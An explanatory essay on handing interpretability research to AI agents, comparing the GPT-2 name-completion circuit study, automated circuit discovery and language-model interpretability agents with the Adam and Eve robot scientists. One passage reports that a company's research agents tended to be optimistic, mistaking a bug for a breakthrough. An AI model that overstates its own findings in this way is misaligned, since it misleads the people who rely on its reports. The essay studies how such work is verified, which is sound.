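# What robot scientists and computer-assisted proofs teach about delegating interpretability research to AI

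## Interpretability research and what delegating it involves

Interpretability research explains what a trained neural network computes by studying its internal workings. Engineers write the training procedure, but training sets the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its answers, and nobody can simply read off from those numbers how the network reaches an answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Tests from the outside show what a network does on the inputs somebody thought to try. Interpretability researchers want to know how the network produces its answers. They hope this will help them predict its behaviour on new inputs and find faults, such as deception, that its answers would not reveal. It is unsettled whether current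 methods are good enough for that.

Until a few years ago, people did nearly all interpretability research by hand, but AI agents now do some of it. An interpretability agent is an AI system that plans and runs experiments on a neural network and reports an explanation. Anyone who uses one has to decide which parts of the research to hand over and how to check the results.

### What researchers look for inside a network

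Most of the work concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. It has a stack of layers between input and output, each with two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then brings in transformed information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Researchers say that the head "attends to" the positions with large weights. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks transform the information at each position separately. Heads and MLP blocks all add their output to a running total, the residual stream, which later components take as input. Because the total is a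 sum, researchers can examine how much each component added.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers study features instead. A feature is a pattern in the network's internal activity, often a direction in the space of possible activity, that tracks a concept and changes the network's behaviour when strengthened or suppressed. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce some behaviour. To test whether a component belongs to a circuit, researchers usually ablate it, which means switching it off or replacing it, and see how the network's output changes. The research produces mechanistic claims, which are statements that a particular part of the network does a particular job.

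Researchers want help mainly because models have so many parts. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers have often studied since, is tiny by current standards. It has 144 attention heads, 12 MLP blocks and roughly 32,000 connections between components. Since each connection may be in a circuit or out of it, there are about 2 to the power of 32,000 candidate circuits for each behaviour. In frontier models, researchers count features in the millions. MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, which describes an interpretability agent that the computer science lab presented in 2023, argues that explaining every computation in models the size of GPT-4 "will almost certainly require more automation".

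There are also too few skilled people for the work. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) note that analysing a circuit has typically taken several researchers substantial time, and they call human expertise a bottleneck. Barez and colleagues more cautiously call it an assumption of automated interpretability that manual analysis holds the field back.

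### How GPT-2 small finds the right name

One study from 2022 shows what the manual work consists of. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, set out to explain how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here "Mary" is the right continuation. Their work had five steps, although they went back and forth between the middle ones:

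1. Choose a behaviour and a way to measure it.
2. Propose which attention heads matter for it.
3. Ablate those heads and measure the effect.
4. State an explanation.
5. Judge whether the explanation is complete.

They chose this behaviour because a simple rule solves it: the answer is whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause. They generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. Their main measure was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task on the same network, because the answer is a single token and the sentences vary in controlled ways, and reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The 99.3% figure from 2022 only compares the two names with each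 other, so the choice of measure affects how good the network appears to be at the task.

To find the heads that matter, the researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching, a technique they developed. It runs the network on a normal sentence but replaces what one head sends along one path with what that head produced on a different sentence, here one with three unrelated names and therefore no right answer. If the logit difference drops sharply, that path was carrying information needed for the task. The method identified heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, near the end of the network, where the first number is the layer and the second the head. The researchers guessed that these heads attend to the right name and copy it to the output. In tests, the heads put an average weight of 0.59 on the right name. When the researchers passed various names through the part of each head that does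 the copying, the same name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. These measurements are the evidence for mechanistic claims such as "head 9.9 copies a name". The researchers called the three heads Name Mover Heads.

The remaining question was why these heads favour Mary over John. Another round of path patching turned up four heads in layers 7 and 8 that lower the Name Movers' attention to the repeated name. Those four depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition. In the finished explanation, the model finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, some of which push the output away from the right answer.

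To ablate a head, or switch it off, the researchers replaced its output with the average output over the sentences with three unrelated names. Setting the output to zero would be cruder, because later components may rely on its usual level. When they ablated all the Name Movers at once, the logit difference surprisingly fell by only 5%, because other heads that had not been doing this job took it over. The researchers called the eight strongest of these Backup Name Mover Heads. They suspect the backups exist because training with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, rewards robustness to missing parts. A head can therefore do important work in the intact network even though removing it changes almost nothing.

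### Judging whether the explanation is complete

Wang and colleagues used three tests. One of them, faithfulness, requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small, where F is the average logit difference, M is the whole network and C is the circuit with every head outside it ablated. This gap was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the network's performance. A smaller circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the whole network, so faithfulness cannot show that a circuit has left something out.

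Completeness is a stricter test. For every subset K of the circuit, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the whole network should have about the same effect, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should stay small. There are far too many subsets to test them all, so the researchers sampled. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. A deliberate search for the worst subset found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the network's full score of 3.56, and the researchers reported that their circuit fails the hardest version of the test. Minimality means that every head in the circuit is needed. Every head passed this test, though some contributed only around 1% of the original score.

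They also used the explanation to make a prediction. If the network relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the network preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence that repeated John instead had no such effect. The researchers conceded that someone could have found this trick without the circuit.

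### Which steps an agent can now run

Researchers first automated the search for the relevant parts. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, described a workflow common to several studies of this kind. Researchers pick a behaviour, a dataset and a measure, choose a level of detail, such as whole heads or single neurons, and then patch away every connection that the behaviour can do without. Conmy and colleagues automated only the patching. Their program, ACDC, starts at the output and goes through the connections one by one, replacing each with its activity on an altered input. It permanently deletes the connection if the network's predictions shift by less than a threshold the user sets. For a behaviour in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000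 connections, all of which people had already found by hand. ACDC was sensitive to the choice of altered inputs and failed at some settings.

ACDC starts from scratch for each new behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a single program by trial and error to prune circuits for twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small, then applied it to seven behaviours that were not in its training. As with ACDC, a person picks the behaviour and the level of detail, and the program does not identify what any component computes.

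Researchers have used language-model agents to work out what a component computes. Haklay and colleagues gave an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 a set of 20 sentences for a task and a list of the components in the task's circuit. In each round, the agent reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses about one component and chooses the next experiments, including ablations. It needed an average of 4.5 rounds per component. Its tasks included name completion in GPT-2 small. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built a similar agent that observes, hypothesises and then tests. They found that it went wrong more often when testing hypotheses than when forming them. They left name completion out of their trials because an agent may remember the published answer.

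So an agent can now carry out the middle steps of the 2022 study: searching for the heads, ablating them, proposing a function for each and testing the proposal. People still usually choose the behaviour to study. For the final judgement, programs compute scores such as faithfulness, but people decide which scores to use and what results are good enough.

### Splitting the work

The research can be divided into hypothesis-setting and verification. Hypothesis-setting means choosing the question, the hypothesis space (the set of answers an investigation can propose) and which hypotheses to test. Verification means deciding whether a proposed answer is correct. The checker is whatever determines this, whether an assay, a program, a held-back answer or a person. In the GPT-2 study, hypothesis-setting included choosing the name task, deciding to look for the answer among attention heads and guessing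 that head 9.9 copies names. Verification included the copying test and the three criteria for the whole circuit.

People and machines can divide interpretability work in several ways. A researcher could have the hunch about head 9.9 and leave a program to run the copying test on a thousand examples. With ACDC, people choose the question and the list of connections, the program proposes a circuit, and people can compare it with one that others worked out by hand. The agent that Haklay and colleagues built picks its own hypotheses and experiments, but only within a circuit that a researcher gives it. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that also selects which features to study, so the machine partly chooses the question. Barez and colleagues recommend that people define the scope, audit a sample of the machine's explanations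 and draw the conclusions, while machines extract, rank and explain.

Whoever chooses which hypotheses to consider limits what even a good search can find. Khadka's program makes this limit easy to measure. It searches only 3,000 of the 32,000 connections, those that a quick estimate ranks highest for the behaviour being studied. Keeping all 3,000 reproduces the network's predictions with a faithfulness between 0.85 and 1.00, depending on the behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match. Better pruning cannot be expected to recover what the estimate left out.

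Agents make proposals easier to produce but not easier to verify. In *You and Your Research Agent*, an account of its own practice, the interpretability company Goodfire points out that an agent writing software can run a test suite to check its code, while research has no equivalent. Goodfire's agents tended to be optimistic, for instance mistaking a bug for a breakthrough, and human checking became the main limit on how many experiments the company could use.

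Other fields have divided this work too, between scientists and laboratory robots, or between mathematicians and computer programs whose proofs nobody can read in full. Four questions make the arrangements comparable:

1. Who fixed the hypothesis space?
2. Who proposed the answer?
3. What checked it?
4. What did people take on trust?

For the GPT-2 study, the researchers defined the space of possible answers as sets of attention heads at particular positions in the sentence. They proposed the answer themselves, using path patching to find likely heads. Programs scored the answer on sentences from the same templates, and the researchers chose the scores and interpreted the results. They left several things unchecked. They did not study the MLP blocks, although the network could no longer do the task when they ablated every MLP block after the first. They assumed that replacing a head's output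 with its average over sentences with three unrelated names is a fair way to turn the head off. For the heads that detect the repeated name, they listed further checks that they had skipped for lack of time.

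## Adam, the robot scientist that studied yeast genes

Adam was a laboratory robot at Aberystwyth University that proposed functions for yeast genes, tested the proposals with growth experiments and interpreted the results. Ross King and his colleagues presented it in *The Automation of Science* (*Science*, 2009). *Automating Science*, by King, Schuler Costa and colleagues, describes it as the first machine to have formed new hypotheses and confirmed them by experiment on its own.

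Adam studied yeast metabolism, the network of chemical reactions by which yeast turns nutrients into more yeast. Enzymes are proteins that speed up these reactions, and genes carry the instructions for making them. For some reactions, biologists had good reason to think that yeast makes an enzyme but did not know which gene encodes it. The team called these enzymes orphan enzymes. Adam's findings took the form "gene X encodes enzyme Y", which assigns a function to one part of a system, much as a mechanistic claim about an attention head does.

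### What people built before the first experiment

King's team wrote a logical model of yeast metabolism covering about 1,200 genes and 800 metabolites, the small molecules that metabolic reactions consume and produce. The model is a network in which enzymes link one metabolite to another, so a program can remove an enzyme and work out whether yeast could still make what it needs to grow. In the paper's *Supporting Online Material*, the team reported that the model matched the leading models of a different type at predicting which gene deletions kill yeast.

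Adam took most of its facts about genes in other organisms from KEGG, a public database of genes and reactions, using a copy the team froze in October 2006. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) reports that people corrected the model by hand wherever they noticed conflicts, before the software generated any hypotheses. The team also directed Adam towards orphan enzymes, as a rule of thumb for finding areas where new knowledge was most likely, and the software applied that rule to the model to pick the enzymes.

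Because of these decisions, Adam could hypothesize only that a yeast gene encodes an enzyme in the model, and only if the gene resembled one that encodes the same enzyme in another organism.

Adam's team wrote that the robot could run cycles of simple experiments without human intellectual input, needing only a technician to restock supplies and remove waste. But they called its hardware and software "brittle". Adam could run for a few days alone, but they advised keeping a technician nearby.

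### From hypothesis to verdict

Adam's software generated its hypotheses in five steps:

1. List the reactions in the model that have no known yeast gene.
2. Keep those whose removal should interfere with growth, because the model then has no path from the starting nutrients to the compounds a cell needs.
3. Look up each enzyme's EC number, a standard code for the reaction it performs, and find genes in other organisms that encode an enzyme with the same number.
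4. Search the yeast genome for genes with similar sequences.
5. Propose that each match encodes the orphan enzyme.

This is abduction, reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Similar sequences suggest that two genes descend from a common ancestor, and if both kept the ancestor's function, the yeast gene does the same job as its relative.

Testing the proposals was harder, because Adam could not observe genes or enzymes. It measured how much light a yeast culture blocks, which indicates how much the yeast has grown. Its freezer held a collection of yeast strains, each missing one gene. If the missing gene encodes the orphan enzyme, then adding a metabolite from that part of the network should affect the mutant differently from normal yeast. The software chose metabolites within two reactions of the enzyme, from those in stock. If G is growth, each experiment compared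 two differences:

D(mutant) = G(mutant, medium + metabolite) − G(mutant, medium)

D(normal) = G(normal, medium + metabolite) − G(normal, medium)

The hypothesis predicts that D(mutant) differs detectably from D(normal). The differences were usually small, since biologists had already found most of the genes whose loss has an obvious effect. Adam therefore grew each of the four combinations in 24 of the 96 wells on a plate, in a pattern that evened out the effects of a well's position. Software fitted growth curves, extracted quantities such as the maximum growth rate, and trained decision trees to tell the mutant's response from the normal one. The reported P value estimates the probability of separating the two responses at least as well if the wells were labeled at random.

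King explained in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists* that the team also designed Adam to save money. Its software gives each hypothesis a probability and each experiment a cost, counting only the price of the chemicals, then looks for a cheap series of experiments that should eliminate all but one hypothesis. Adam's semi-automated predecessor from 2004 had rediscovered known gene functions in one yeast pathway. To demonstrate repeated cycles of experiments, the team had Adam redo that work, and it did slightly better.

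In the study of orphan enzymes, Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. It took 6,657,024 measurements, which made up 26,495 growth curves.

### A complete log

Because software planned the experiments and controlled the instruments, Adam could record why it ran each experiment as well as what happened. The team wrote a formal vocabulary for these records, LABORS, and used it to organise the work into more than 10,000 research units nested ten levels deep. One branch runs from the search for new science through a particular enzyme, the gene YER152C and the addition of lysine to a single replicate, which holds 298 measurements of growth and 51 from the preceding stage. The team argued in *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* that such records are a natural by-product of automation, while human scientists do not routinely produce them.

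The log was useful for a question Adam had not been given. When the team compared growth rates across the strains, most of the mutants grew slightly faster than normal yeast. This casts doubt on the common assumption that evolution has tuned normal yeast to grow as fast as possible.

People had to correct the log too. The web page that lists the files, *Supporting Online Material for the paper "The Automation of Science"*, has a note from May 2010 that the team had corrected the mislabeled relation connecting the research units. More importantly, readers can use such a log to trace how Adam reached a conclusion, but it contains only the explanations that the software considered.

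### The lysine enzyme

The team examined one enzyme, 2-aminoadipate transaminase, more closely than the others. It carries out a step in the process by which fungi make lysine, an amino acid. Researchers have studied it since the 1950s, partly because animals lack this pathway, so a drug that blocked it might kill fungi without harming patients. By the 1960s they knew that yeast has at least two versions of the enzyme, but it remained unclear which genes encode them.

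The only gene in Adam's database with the right EC number came from the brown rat. The sequence search found three similar genes in yeast: YER152C, YJL060W and YGL202W. Adam grew the three corresponding mutants with and without lysine, 2-aminoadipate and saccharopine, which lie close to the enzyme in the pathway. The results fitted all three hypotheses, with P values of 0.0332 for YER152C, 0.0084 for YJL060W and below 0.0001 for YGL202W.

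This evidence was indirect, because a mutant can respond oddly to lysine for reasons unrelated to the enzyme. People then purified the protein that each gene encodes and mixed it with the ingredients of the reaction. If the protein was the enzyme, the reaction would produce glutamate, which a second enzyme would break down, releasing a compound that absorbs light at 340 nanometres. Absorbance rose with all three proteins. The controls were a mixture with no protein and one with the protein of YDL168W, a gene that Adam had linked to a different enzyme.

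They also deleted the genes in pairs. When several genes do the same job, deleting one may change little because the others compensate, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small. Yeast lacking both YGL202W and YJL060W died. Yeast lacking both YGL202W and YER152C responded to the added metabolite more strongly than either single mutant. Yeast lacking both YJL060W and YER152C behaved much like yeast lacking only YJL060W. The team judged all three results consistent with Adam's conclusions, though they wrote that YER152C only "probably" encodes the enzyme.

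The team's *Summary of Evidence About the Genes* compares the sizes of the proteins with the enzyme sizes that biochemists measured in 1969, and not all of them match. The YJL060W protein is known to form pairs, which would weigh about 100 kilodaltons and match one version of the enzyme. The YGL202W protein weighs about 56 kilodaltons, while the other version of the enzyme weighed about 140. The team suggested that measurement error or a later modification of the protein could explain the mismatch, but did not settle which.

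The assays checked Adam's conclusions independently of its methods, because a fault in its growth experiments or its model would not produce the same error in a test on purified protein. But members of the team that built Adam ran the assays, and King wrote two years later that, as far as he knew, nobody outside his group had tried to reproduce the results.

Biologists have taken up the findings unevenly. The Saccharomyces Genome Database (SGD), a public reference on yeast genes, cites Adam's paper on its *YER152C* page and describes the gene's protein as having 2-aminoadipate transaminase activity. Its short description of YJL060W, in *BNA3 / YJL060W Overview*, gives a different activity and omits this one. *Interconnected Set of Enzymes Provide Lysine Biosynthetic Intermediates and Ornithine Derivatives*, a 2023 review, still calls the fungal enzyme "poorly known" and reports two versions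 in yeast, whereas Adam's results point to three genes.

### What people found when they checked the rest

Adam confirmed 12 hypotheses that had no earlier evidence behind them, at P below 0.05, and this was the main result. The count of 12 depended heavily on people. Of the 20 hypotheses, 18 passed the threshold. The team searched the literature and found that other researchers had already supported five of these and that one was probably wrong, which left 12. Of the two that missed the threshold, one also had support in the literature, and the other has neither clear growth evidence nor earlier support.

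Only two of the 12 genes, YJL060W and YER152C, went through the purified-protein test. The third gene in the lysine case, YGL202W, was already known. The evidence for the other ten is Adam's growth data, the sequence similarity and people's judgement that nothing in the literature contradicts the result. Several of these genes already had another known function, which the team counted against Adam only if it could explain the growth data by itself.

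That judgement was difficult because reference sources disagree. The team's notes from checking one gene, *YJL060W (BNA3)* (2008), record that two databases described it as one kind of enzyme, while a third listed its similarity to another kind. A different group's experiment in 2008 then supported the third database.

| Gene | Enzyme Adam proposed | P value | What people found |
|---|---|---|---|
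| YIL033C | Glutaminase | below 0.0001 | Probably wrong |
| YGL202W | 2-aminoadipate transaminase | below 0.0001 | Already in the literature; protein test agreed |
| YJL060W | 2-aminoadipate transaminase | 0.0084 | New; protein test agreed |
| YER152C | 2-aminoadipate transaminase | 0.0332 | New; protein test agreed |
| YLR017W | Purine-nucleoside phosphorylase | 0.1421 | Already in the literature |

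In these five cases, a lower P value did not mean that a hypothesis was more likely to be right. The hypothesis that was probably wrong had one of the strongest results, and a correct one had the weakest of all 20.

The functions of six genes were already known, but Adam treated them as unknown because its database was incomplete. The team counted these genes as a positive control, a test where the right answer is known. Adam had no access to the published evidence, and its experiments detected five of the six. This suggests that Adam usually detects a correct hypothesis. It does not show how often Adam accepts a false one, since all six hypotheses were true. Even the lysine enzyme was not strictly an orphan, as KEGG already listed YGL202W for it.

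Adam wrongly concluded that YIL033C encodes glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down glutamine. The model predicted that 11 metabolites would affect the mutant differently from normal yeast, and all 11 did. But other researchers had good experimental evidence that the gene encodes part of a protein kinase, which controls the activity of other enzymes. Losing that control can disturb growth in many conditions, which may explain everything Adam measured.

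Adam's model contained no control mechanisms, so the software could not propose that this gene regulates other enzymes. The statistical test compared the mutant's response with that of normal yeast, and the very low P value is good evidence that they differed. Concluding from this difference that the gene encodes glutaminase relied on the model, and repeating the experiment would only have made that conclusion look more certain. A person found the problem by reading the literature. The team left open the possibility that the gene both encodes glutaminase and regulates other enzymes, and noted that mutants of this gene are sensitive to a shortage of ammonium.

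Sparkes and colleagues argue that database errors do limited harm, because a wrong entry usually leads to a wrong hypothesis, which the experiment then refutes. That holds when the experiment can distinguish the wrong hypothesis from the right one. For YIL033C, the problem was missing knowledge, and the experiment supported the wrong hypothesis. Sparkes and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may have more trouble than a person where it lacks broader background knowledge, and give this gene as their example.

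Adding control mechanisms to a model has turned out to be hard. In *Investigating uncharacterised genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using robot scientists*, Bjurström, Gower and colleagues, including King (2026), studied a yeast gene, YGR067C, that they suspected of regulating other genes. This time people proposed the hypothesis, based on the resemblance between the gene's protein and a known regulator, and a later robot, Eve, grew the yeast. A list of respiratory pathways that people drew up in advance predicted the effects of removing YGR067C reasonably well, with gene activity falling in several of those pathways. Of the two computer models of yeast used to predict the wider effects, one got the direction of change right for 2% of the genes it flagged and the other for about a fifth. The researchers called their causal claim provisional, partly because they had not put the gene back to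 see whether the effects went away.

Adam was right that YLR017W encodes a purine-nucleoside phosphorylase, but its evidence was not statistically significant (P = 0.1421). The gene has a close relative, YLR209C, which arose when a stretch of DNA was copied, and Adam correctly linked that gene to the same enzyme. Such overlap is common among the genes Adam studied, 14 of which have relatives elsewhere in the yeast genome. The team thinks this redundancy is the most likely reason biologists had missed the genes' functions for decades. It also weakens the signal Adam depended on, since a relative can partly make up for a missing gene.

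The team also trusted closed-source software, written by the laboratory automation company Caliper Life Sciences, to control the robots. Sparkes and colleagues admitted that a person notices a faulty plate or a misplaced tray more easily than the robot does, and that Adam was not yet cost-effective compared with human scientists.

### Whether the answers were already in the set-up

People supplied the model, the database and the rule for matching genes, so it is fair to ask whether Adam discovered anything. King's team raised this objection and traced it to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 19th century that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In 2009 they conceded that Adam's knowledge was "of a modest kind", but said it was not trivial and pointed to the lysine enzyme, where Adam may have solved a 50-year-old puzzle. King later borrowed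 the computer scientist Alan Turing's analogy that teachers do not get all the credit for what their pupils discover.

King, Schuler Costa and colleagues conceded that the objection "has real teeth", because Adam and Eve are far from being agents that seek out their own scientific problems. They replied that the robots learn from observing the physical world, so the robots' conclusions do not follow from the program alone.

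The objection is strong against the claim that Adam formed its own hypotheses, but much weaker against the claim that its experiments produced new evidence. The 20 hypotheses followed from the set-up, since anyone who ran the same search on the same database would have got the same list. Biologists also had part of the lysine answer from sequences years earlier. Iraqui and colleagues (1998) had placed the YGL202W protein in a family of five that specialise in this kind of reaction, and SGD cites their paper next to Adam's in its entry for YER152C. But the set-up didn't determine how the mutants would grow. Two of the 20 hypotheses failed to reach the threshold, and nobody could have said which ones before Adam ran the experiments.

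The physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams made a broader criticism in a letter to *Science*. They argued that the team was "seriously mistaken about the nature of the scientific enterprise", because machines might automate routine science but not the kind that overturns existing theories. Byrne, Liakata and colleagues (2009), in *Make way for robot scientists*, replied that most science is routine and worth automating. They agreed that no machine could yet do revolutionary science, but compared automating science to computer chess, where programs improved gradually to world championship level. The comparison leaves out a difference that King himself pointed out in *Scientific American*. Chess has 64 squares and 32 pieces, so a program can represent every legal position, whereas Adam's model of yeast had no place for what YIL033C probably does.

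## Eve, the robot scientist that screened drugs and repeated published experiments

Eve is the laboratory robot that Ross King's group built after Adam. Adam proposed functions for genes and tested its own proposals, while Eve has mainly chosen which tests to run and checked claims that people had already made. King (2026) draws a similar distinction in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, writing that Adam worked from explicit, competing hypotheses and Eve searched efficiently through a large set of possible experiments.

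### How Eve screens compounds

The group designed Eve for the early stage of drug discovery. Researchers at this stage start with an assay, a cheap test of whether a compound looks promising, and run it on a library of thousands of stored compounds. A compound that passes is called a hit. Few compounds in any library really work, so many hits are false alarms and researchers have to retest them. Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015), in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, described three modes in which Eve does this work:

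1. **Library screening.** Eve tests compounds without learning anything along the way. A search for a new drug begins with a random part of the library.
2. **Hit confirmation.** Eve retests each hit several times and at several doses.
3. **Intelligent screening.** Eve fits a formula that predicts a compound's activity from its chemical structure, uses the formula to choose untested compounds, tests them and fits the formula again.

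Chemists call such a formula a QSAR, for quantitative structure-activity relationship. They normally use it to decide which new compounds to make. Eve has no equipment for making compounds, so it picks from those already in its library.

Eve's formula is simple. A list of zeros and ones, x, records which short chains of atoms a compound contains. The predicted activity is w·x, where w is a list of weights, one for each chain. Eve chooses the weights that minimise

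Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is the measured activity of compound i. The second term keeps the weights small, which stops the formula from fitting noise. The same method gives an uncertainty for each prediction, and Eve prefers compounds that combine high predicted activity with high uncertainty. If it looked only at predicted activity, it would keep testing close relatives of the hits it already had. Eve chooses 64 compounds per batch and builds the batch greedily, since finding the best possible set of 64 would take far too much computing.

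Eve tests only one kind of hypothesis, that compounds containing certain chains of atoms are more active in a particular assay. Williams and colleagues wrote that human intellectual effort was limited to engineering the assays and defining the learning problem. But they also compared several ways of combining the screening data with the retests, and kept the one that worked best. Technicians started some of the programs by hand between steps.

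### When choosing compounds saved money

A fair comparison between intelligent screening and testing everything needs thousands of learning cycles, more than the team could run in the laboratory. They simulated the cycles instead. Eve had already tested all of the roughly 14,400 compounds in one library against several assays. Whenever the simulated Eve chose a compound, the program looked up the recorded result. The team then calculated

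gain = cost saved on untested compounds − cost of missed hits − cost of the learning cycles

In a simulated search for drugs against one malaria enzyme, the best time to stop was after Eve had tested between a third and a half of the library. Selection by AI was economical under most of the costs the team tried, and its advantage was greatest when the compounds were expensive, the learning cycles were fast and the library was large. When a missed hit costs much more than a compound, testing everything can be the better choice. The advantage for large libraries depends on the assumption, which the team considered conservative, that hits are equally common in libraries of any size.

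The simulation compared Eve with a weak baseline, a robot that tests the whole library in random order. Williams and colleagues expected that testing the most chemically varied compounds first would also beat random order, but they did not try it. The recorded results also came from the mode that produces false alarms, so some of the hits that the simulated Eve found may not have been real. The team acknowledged that early discovery accounts for a fairly small part of the cost of a new drug.

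### TNP-470, from hit to enzyme test

Eve's best-known result concerns TNP-470, a compound researchers had investigated as a cancer drug. The target was dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that cells need to make DNA. Some malaria drugs work by blocking the parasite's DHFR, but many parasites have become resistant to them.

People built the assay by replacing the DHFR gene in yeast with the version from *Plasmodium vivax*, one of the parasites that cause malaria. They made other strains with a drug-resistant version of the parasite gene and with the human gene. A useful compound slows the strains with parasite genes but not the strain with the human gene. This comparison also filters out compounds that are simply poisonous, although a compound could still harm human cells in ways that yeast would not reveal. Each assay took about a month of one person's time and cost about $15,000.

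Eve then tested about 1,600 approved drugs and retested the hits at a range of doses. TNP-470 strongly slowed the yeast that depended on the *P. vivax* enzyme. When the researchers tested the compound on the enzyme itself, 0.16 micromolar halved the activity of the parasite's version, while halving the activity of the human version took more than 165 micromolar. This was an independent check on the yeast assay, because a compound that slowed yeast for an unrelated reason would not have blocked the enzyme. As with Adam's lysine enzyme, though, the team that built the robot did the check.

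Eve found TNP-470 without AI selection, by testing the whole library and retesting the hits. The team considered the library too small for intelligent screening. Other researchers had already shown that the compound slows a related malaria parasite, *P. falciparum*, and reduces infection in mice, by acting on a different enzyme. Eve added evidence of a second target. If the compound does act on both enzymes, a parasite would have to change both at once to become resistant.

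The finding has not become a treatment. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, a review from September 2026, still describes it as "potential activity against malaria". King's group now gives more weight to triclosan, an antimicrobial used in toothpaste. *Genesis* (Tiukova, Brunnsåker and colleagues, 2024), their account of a newer robot, calls triclosan Eve's most significant discovery. It blocks DHFR from both parasites, including drug-resistant forms.

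### Repeating published experiments on breast cancer

The group later used Eve to check other people's results. *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot* (Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues, 2022) started from 12,260 papers on breast cancer. Text-mining software found 35,925 statements in these papers that a drug changes the expression of a gene, meaning how actively cells use the gene.

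The team could afford to test only a small fraction of these. They kept statements about genes that appear in two computer models of breast cancer, and dropped those involving drugs that were hard to buy. People then chose cancer drugs and dietary supplements, preferring the cheaper ones. That left 74 statements, such as "curcumin lowers the expression of CCND1".

Two teams worked months apart in the same laboratory, using Eve and closely related procedures. They treated two breast cancer cell lines, MCF7 and MDA-MB-231, and measured each gene's expression. They counted a change as significant if a sign test, which compares the number of repeats that went up with the number that went down, gave P below 0.05. The hypotheses came from the papers and nobody needed to revise them, so Eve did not run a closed loop.

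| Label | What Eve had to find | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | A significant change, by at least one team in at least one cell line | 43 |
| Reproducible | The published change, in the same cell line as the original | 6 |
| Robust (minor) | The published change in MDA-MB-231, when the original used MCF7 | 4 |
| Robust (major) | The published change in either line, when the original used neither | 12 |

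Roper and colleagues report 22 statements as reproducible or robust, but only 21 are distinct, because the effect of the drug SAHA on the gene CCND1 was both and is counted twice. That effect was also the best supported, since both teams found it in both cell lines.

The 43 statements counted as "repeatable" do not all agree with the papers they came from. One paper reported that resveratrol raises the expression of PTEN, a gene that suppresses tumours. In Eve's tests, expression fell in both cell lines, yet the statement still counts among the 43. The standard was also low, because two teams and two cell lines gave each statement up to four chances to pass. If the four tests were independent, a statement about a drug with no effect could pass by chance in up to about 19% of cases.

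People had to read the papers before anyone could call a result reproducible, because the software could not reliably tell which cells an experiment had used. They read the papers behind the 43 repeatable statements and found 19 that concerned MCF7 and four that concerned MDA-MB-231. In four cases they could not find the statement the software had extracted. In one more, the software recorded that the drug fulvestrant lowers the expression of ERBB3, while the paper reported an increase. Eve also found an increase, so without the correction a successful reproduction would have looked like a contradiction.

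Two of the software's mistakes led to what the team called serendipitous discoveries. It had wrongly extracted claims that silibinin, a plant compound, lowers the expression of the genes PTEN and uPA. When Eve tested these claims, the expression of both genes fell significantly in MCF7 cells. But each result came from only one of the teams, so these are leads for further testing.

Failing to reproduce a statement does not show that it is false. Roper and colleagues point out that cell lines change as laboratories grow them, that their own procedures differed from the original ones and that their measurements could be wrong. Some papers had measured the amount of protein, while Eve measured gene expression, and the two do not always change together.

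Testing the 74 statements took about 18 months. The team estimated that testing the rest would take five years and about $10 million, or $278 per statement. A separate project in which people repeated cancer experiments by hand cost $52,574 per paper, but it covered each paper's main results and included correspondence with the original researchers.

### Drug pairs proposed by GPT-4

King's group has also tested hypotheses from a language model. In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models* (2025), Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for pairs of affordable drugs that would harm MCF7 cells, spare a line of non-cancerous breast cells and work better together than apart. GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs of drugs used for conditions other than cancer. The team found none of the pairs in the cancer literature, although other researchers had tried several of the drugs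 individually on MCF7.

The team scored each pair by how much its effect exceeded that of the stronger drug alone. Five of the 12 pairs had positive scores, and three did better than both positive controls, which were pairs of established breast cancer drugs. The controls did not set a demanding standard, since one scored only 1.02 and the other scored below zero. GPT-4 had chosen the controls as well, and the researchers conceded that it might have been wiser to make that choice themselves.

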